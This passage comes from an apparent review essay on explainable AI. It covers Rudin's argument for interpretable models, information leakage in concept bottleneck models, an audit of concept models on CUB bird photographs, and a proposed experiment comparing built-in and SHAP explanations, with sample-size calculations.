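Testing only correct predictions hides a similar fault. Suppose method A convinces people of 90% of correct predictions and 90% of wrong ones, while method B convinces them of 85% and 30%. B is far more useful, but A scores higher if every prediction in the test is correct. A also scores higher, 90% to about 82%, on a random sample of predictions from a model that is 95% accurate.

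Any new method can look good when compared with weak alternatives. SelfExplain's judges saw a form of gradient saliency that dates from 2014, but they never saw explanations based on attention, the weights that a transformer gives to different words. Attention did better than gradients in the sufficiency test, where a new classifier received only the explanations. The classifier's accuracy was 0.84 with SelfExplain's phrases from the review, 0.81 with attention-based explanations, and at most 0.70 with gradient-based ones.

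The raters may also differ from the people who will use the explanations. SelfExplain's judges were computer science students, who can probably read a heat map more easily than most people. The laypeople in HIVE could not check a bird's markings as an ornithologist would. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues found that experts cared much more than laypeople about whether highlights matched what they knew, so the two groups might rank the same methods differently.

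### Rudin's case for built-in explanations

Many researchers would prefer self-explaining models regardless of how people rate the explanations, because they expect the explanations to be accurate. Rudin makes the best-known argument for this. She describes an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained, for example to a short list of rules, so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what is known about the subject. The model's computation is itself the explanation, so the explanation must match what the model computes.

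Cynthia Rudin uses "post-hoc explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the original. If the imitation were completely faithful, it would be identical to the original, which nobody would then need. An imitation of a model too complicated to understand must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users cannot tell when.

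Even near-perfect agreement between the predictions of a model and an imitation of it would not show that the two work the same way. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin describes, so an imitation that uses race could make nearly the same predictions. An explanation that named race would fit the original model's predictions but be wrong about how the model made them.

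Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that needs more than 130 pieces of information.

The argument is strongest for models that small. It is less convincing as a case against every post-hoc explanation, because an explanation of one prediction can be incomplete without being false. Exact SHAP scores, for example, correctly report averages of real changes in the output. Rudin would call them summaries of predictions rather than explanations. That wording would be sensible, since readers may mistake a summary for an account of the model's steps, but it doesn't make the scores wrong.

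People may also see only part of an interpretable model, as they did with Bogani and colleagues' concept boxes. Rudin's argument does not apply to SelfExplain, because the model's prediction does not depend on its phrases.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) restates Rudin's argument and concludes that the second model a post-hoc method uses to explain the original is either unfaithful or not known to be faithful. But the faithfulness of many self-explaining neural networks is also unknown until someone tests it.

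### Concepts that carry hidden information

Concept bottleneck models seem to meet Rudin's condition, because their predictions depend on the concept scores alone. However, a score can contain more information than the concept's name suggests, which researchers call leakage.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) demonstrate leakage with an artificial two-concept task in which the label is positive if either concept is present. They trained the encoder and predictor together and gave little weight to concept accuracy. The score for the first concept then became a strong predictor of both the label and the second concept. As an invented example, the first concept might score 0.1 when both concepts are absent and 0.4 when only the second is present. A user sees "absent" both times, but the predictor can use the difference in scores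 to distinguish the two cases.

They define leakage from the label into concept $j$ as

$$I(\hat c_j;y)>I(c_j;y)$$

Here $c_j$ is the true concept, $\hat c_j$ is the model's score for it, and $y$ is the label. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score leaks if it contains more information about the label than the true concept does.

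Their medical example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the model has learned to encode signs of spread in the aggressiveness score, a doctor who corrects that score will also erase this hidden information. The recommendation may then change for reasons unrelated to how aggressive the tumour looks.

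Parisini and colleagues define leakage so that it cannot occur if developers train the encoder and predictor separately and round every score to "present" or "absent" before the prediction. Bogani and colleagues trained the two parts separately, so training did not reward the encoder for putting extra information about the label in its scores. But their predictor used unrounded scores, so the definition does not fully rule out leakage.

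### An audit of concept models on bird photographs

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested several models on CUB, the collection of bird photographs Koh and colleagues had used. Most concept models for these photographs learn from labels that describe the species, so every picture of a species has the same 112 labels, even if the bird has its back to the camera. These labels match annotators' judgements of the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model could therefore score 100% on concept accuracy by recognising the species and looking up its labels.

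The best simple classifier given only the annotators' judgements of each photograph identified the correct species, out of 200, 37.5% of the time. A concept bottleneck model that saw the photographs reached 72.6% when trained on species-level labels, which are the same for every picture of a species, and 58.2% when trained on photograph-level labels. When the researchers rounded the species-level model's scores to "present" or "absent", a simple classifier could still identify the species from them 68% of the time. Rounding therefore does not remove the extra information when a model is trained on species-level labels.

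These gaps suggest, but do not prove, that the models use information the named concepts do not express. Only one annotator judged each photograph, and some judgements were wrong. A network may also detect shades of colour that a yes-or-no label cannot record.

The evidence is clearer for concept embedding models, a variant that shows the user one score per concept but passes a longer list of numbers to the predictor. With species-level labels, such a model was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 69.7% for a simple classifier that used only the displayed scores. With photograph-level labels, the gap was 15 percentage points.

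The researchers then blurred the part of the bird that each concept described. On average, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random part. But the blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a user would have seen nearly the same concepts beside a different prediction.

In another test, they built a model that could use only small patches of the image, so that they could trace each score to its source. With species-level labels, scores for head concepts peaked near the head 80% of the time, but scores for body concepts peaked near the body only 18% of the time. For body concepts, the model often used the head, which is good evidence of the species but not of a striped chest. With photograph-level labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

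The blurring test did not include an ordinary concept bottleneck model, and other datasets may have better labels. The results are still relevant to the sparrow experiment, whose encoder also learned from CUB. Bogani and colleagues checked by hand that every concept was visible in their test photographs, but the score for "striped chest" could have come from another part of the bird.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that leakage is not always a fault, because the evidence that it makes models harder to interpret is often inconclusive and real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. When the list is incomplete, a model may need some leakage to be accurate and to respond well to corrections. Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be harmless but want researchers to find out where the extra information comes from. Even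 when leakage is useful, the displayed concepts leave out part of what determined the prediction, so researchers who compare concepts with heat maps should test the faithfulness of both.

### A defence of post-hoc explanations in medicine

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that explanations that only approximate a model can still help doctors anticipate how a system will behave, make more accurate decisions and justify them.

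Their main evidence on accuracy is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, which also supplied the circuit-board scenario that Truss and colleagues used. Radiologists with heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than radiologists with only the model's output. People with heat maps were also more likely to follow right predictions and overrule wrong ones. This is good evidence that post-hoc explanations can be useful, but it does not answer Rudin, because it compares heat maps with no explanation rather than with an interpretable model.

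Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects a proposal, citing a lack of money, but is really worried about how it would affect the manager's own role. Lack of money is still a good justification, though Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that the manager would not change the decision if money became available. An unfaithful explanation can similarly give adequate grounds for a prediction while misleading people about what would change it.

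Hatherley and colleagues also argue that people rely on human experts whose stated reasons often differ from how those experts reached their judgements. But doctors have other grounds for relying on a colleague, such as the colleague's training and past results. Hatherley and colleagues recommend giving users similar information about AI systems, including their reliability and known weaknesses. If that information is what makes reliance reasonable, researchers still need to measure what the explanation adds.

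### A fairer experiment

Several of these problems disappear if both explanations describe the same prediction by the same network. For film reviews, researchers could train a transformer to read the whole review, give each phrase a score $r_j$, and compute its prediction from those scores alone:

$$P(\text{positive})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j r_j)}}$$

where $b$ is a constant. The scores are the network's own explanation. For the post-hoc explanation, the researchers could apply SHAP to the sum in the exponent, treating the same phrases as the players. The network must read each phrase in context for this to work. If each score depended only on its own phrase, and a missing phrase counted as zero, exact SHAP scores would be identical to the network's scores and there would be nothing to compare.

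The experiment could then proceed as follows.

1. **Test faithfulness.** For each explanation, the researchers delete the three phrases with the highest scores, record how far the output moves, and compare this with deleting three random phrases. The built-in scores might do worse, because a network that reads the whole review can let one phrase's score carry information about another.
2. **Use one display.** Both explanations appear as three phrases with bars on a common scale, and participants do not know which is which. The researchers also report how often the two lists are the same, since people cannot prefer one of two identical lists.
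3. **Add two controls.** One is no explanation. The other is a placebic display of three random phrases with equal bars and the caption "The model read these phrases", which is true but uninformative.
4. **Balance the reviews.** Right and wrong predictions are equally common for both positive and negative reviews, and participants never see the true label. Each review appears equally often with every display.
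5. **Test prediction first.** The researchers randomly assign each participant to one of the four displays. Participants study 16 reviews with the model's predictions and that display, then predict the output for 32 new reviews without explanations. This part needs separate groups because people would carry what they learned about the network from one display to the next.
6. **Collect ratings afterwards.** Everyone now sees further reviews with all four displays, one at a time, and rates trust in each prediction. For the three displays with content, they also rate justification and understandability. The researchers analyse right and wrong predictions separately, because a useful explanation should widen the gap in trust between them.

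### How many participants it needs

For the ratings, each participant has an average for the built-in explanations and an average for the post-hoc ones. Suppose the researchers want to detect a true difference of $\delta=0.3$ points, and that the difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma=1$ across participants. For 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference) at the 5% significance level, they need

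$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{7.84}{0.09}\approx 87$$

A calculation that allows for having to estimate the standard deviation gives about 90.

A standard deviation of 1 is a cautious assumption. Truss and colleagues' results imply about 0.75 for stated understanding and 0.66 for trust, which would reduce the required sample to about 49 people for understanding and 38 for trust. But their participants rated seven charts in each condition, and averages of fewer ratings would vary more. Testing the built-in explanations against all three other displays, with the significance level divided by three, would require about 116 people.

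Testing whether one explanation widens the gap in trust between right and wrong predictions requires more people, because it measures a difference between two differences, each based on half as many reviews. If most of the variation comes from individual ratings, the standard deviation doubles and the study needs four times as many people, or about 350.

The prediction test needs the largest sample because it compares separate groups. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, detecting a five-point difference between two groups takes

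$$2\times(1.96+0.84)^2\times\frac{15^2}{5^2}\approx 141$$

people in each group, or about 565 for all four. This is feasible. Kim and colleagues paid $12 an hour, and one of their studies with 50 people cost $70. At that rate, half an hour from 565 people would cost about $3,400.

### Questions the design would leave open

The experiment could not show whether a self-explaining network is worth building. Training a network to predict through phrase scores may make it easier to explain by any method, including SHAP, and a tie between the two explanations would hide that benefit. Researchers could add an ordinary network with SHAP explanations, but it would make some different predictions, so they would again be comparing different models. They could use only reviews on which the two networks agree, but this would leave out the reviews where the choice of network matters.

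Showing every explanation in the same format also removes differences that are part of the methods. Users can correct a concept and see how the prediction changes, or use a prototype to compare a new case with an old one. They can't do either with a list of three phrases, so results from a study that used such a list would apply only to explanations that score parts of a text.

The balanced set of reviews also differs from ordinary use because half of the predictions would be wrong. People who use a classifier with 95% accuracy rarely see a mistake and may stop checking. People can also judge a film review for themselves, which is often impossible with a medical scan or a loan application.

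Finally, the ratings and the prediction test might favour different explanations. People might find the built-in phrases a better justification but learn more about the network from SHAP. The choice would then depend on what the user needs the explanation for.
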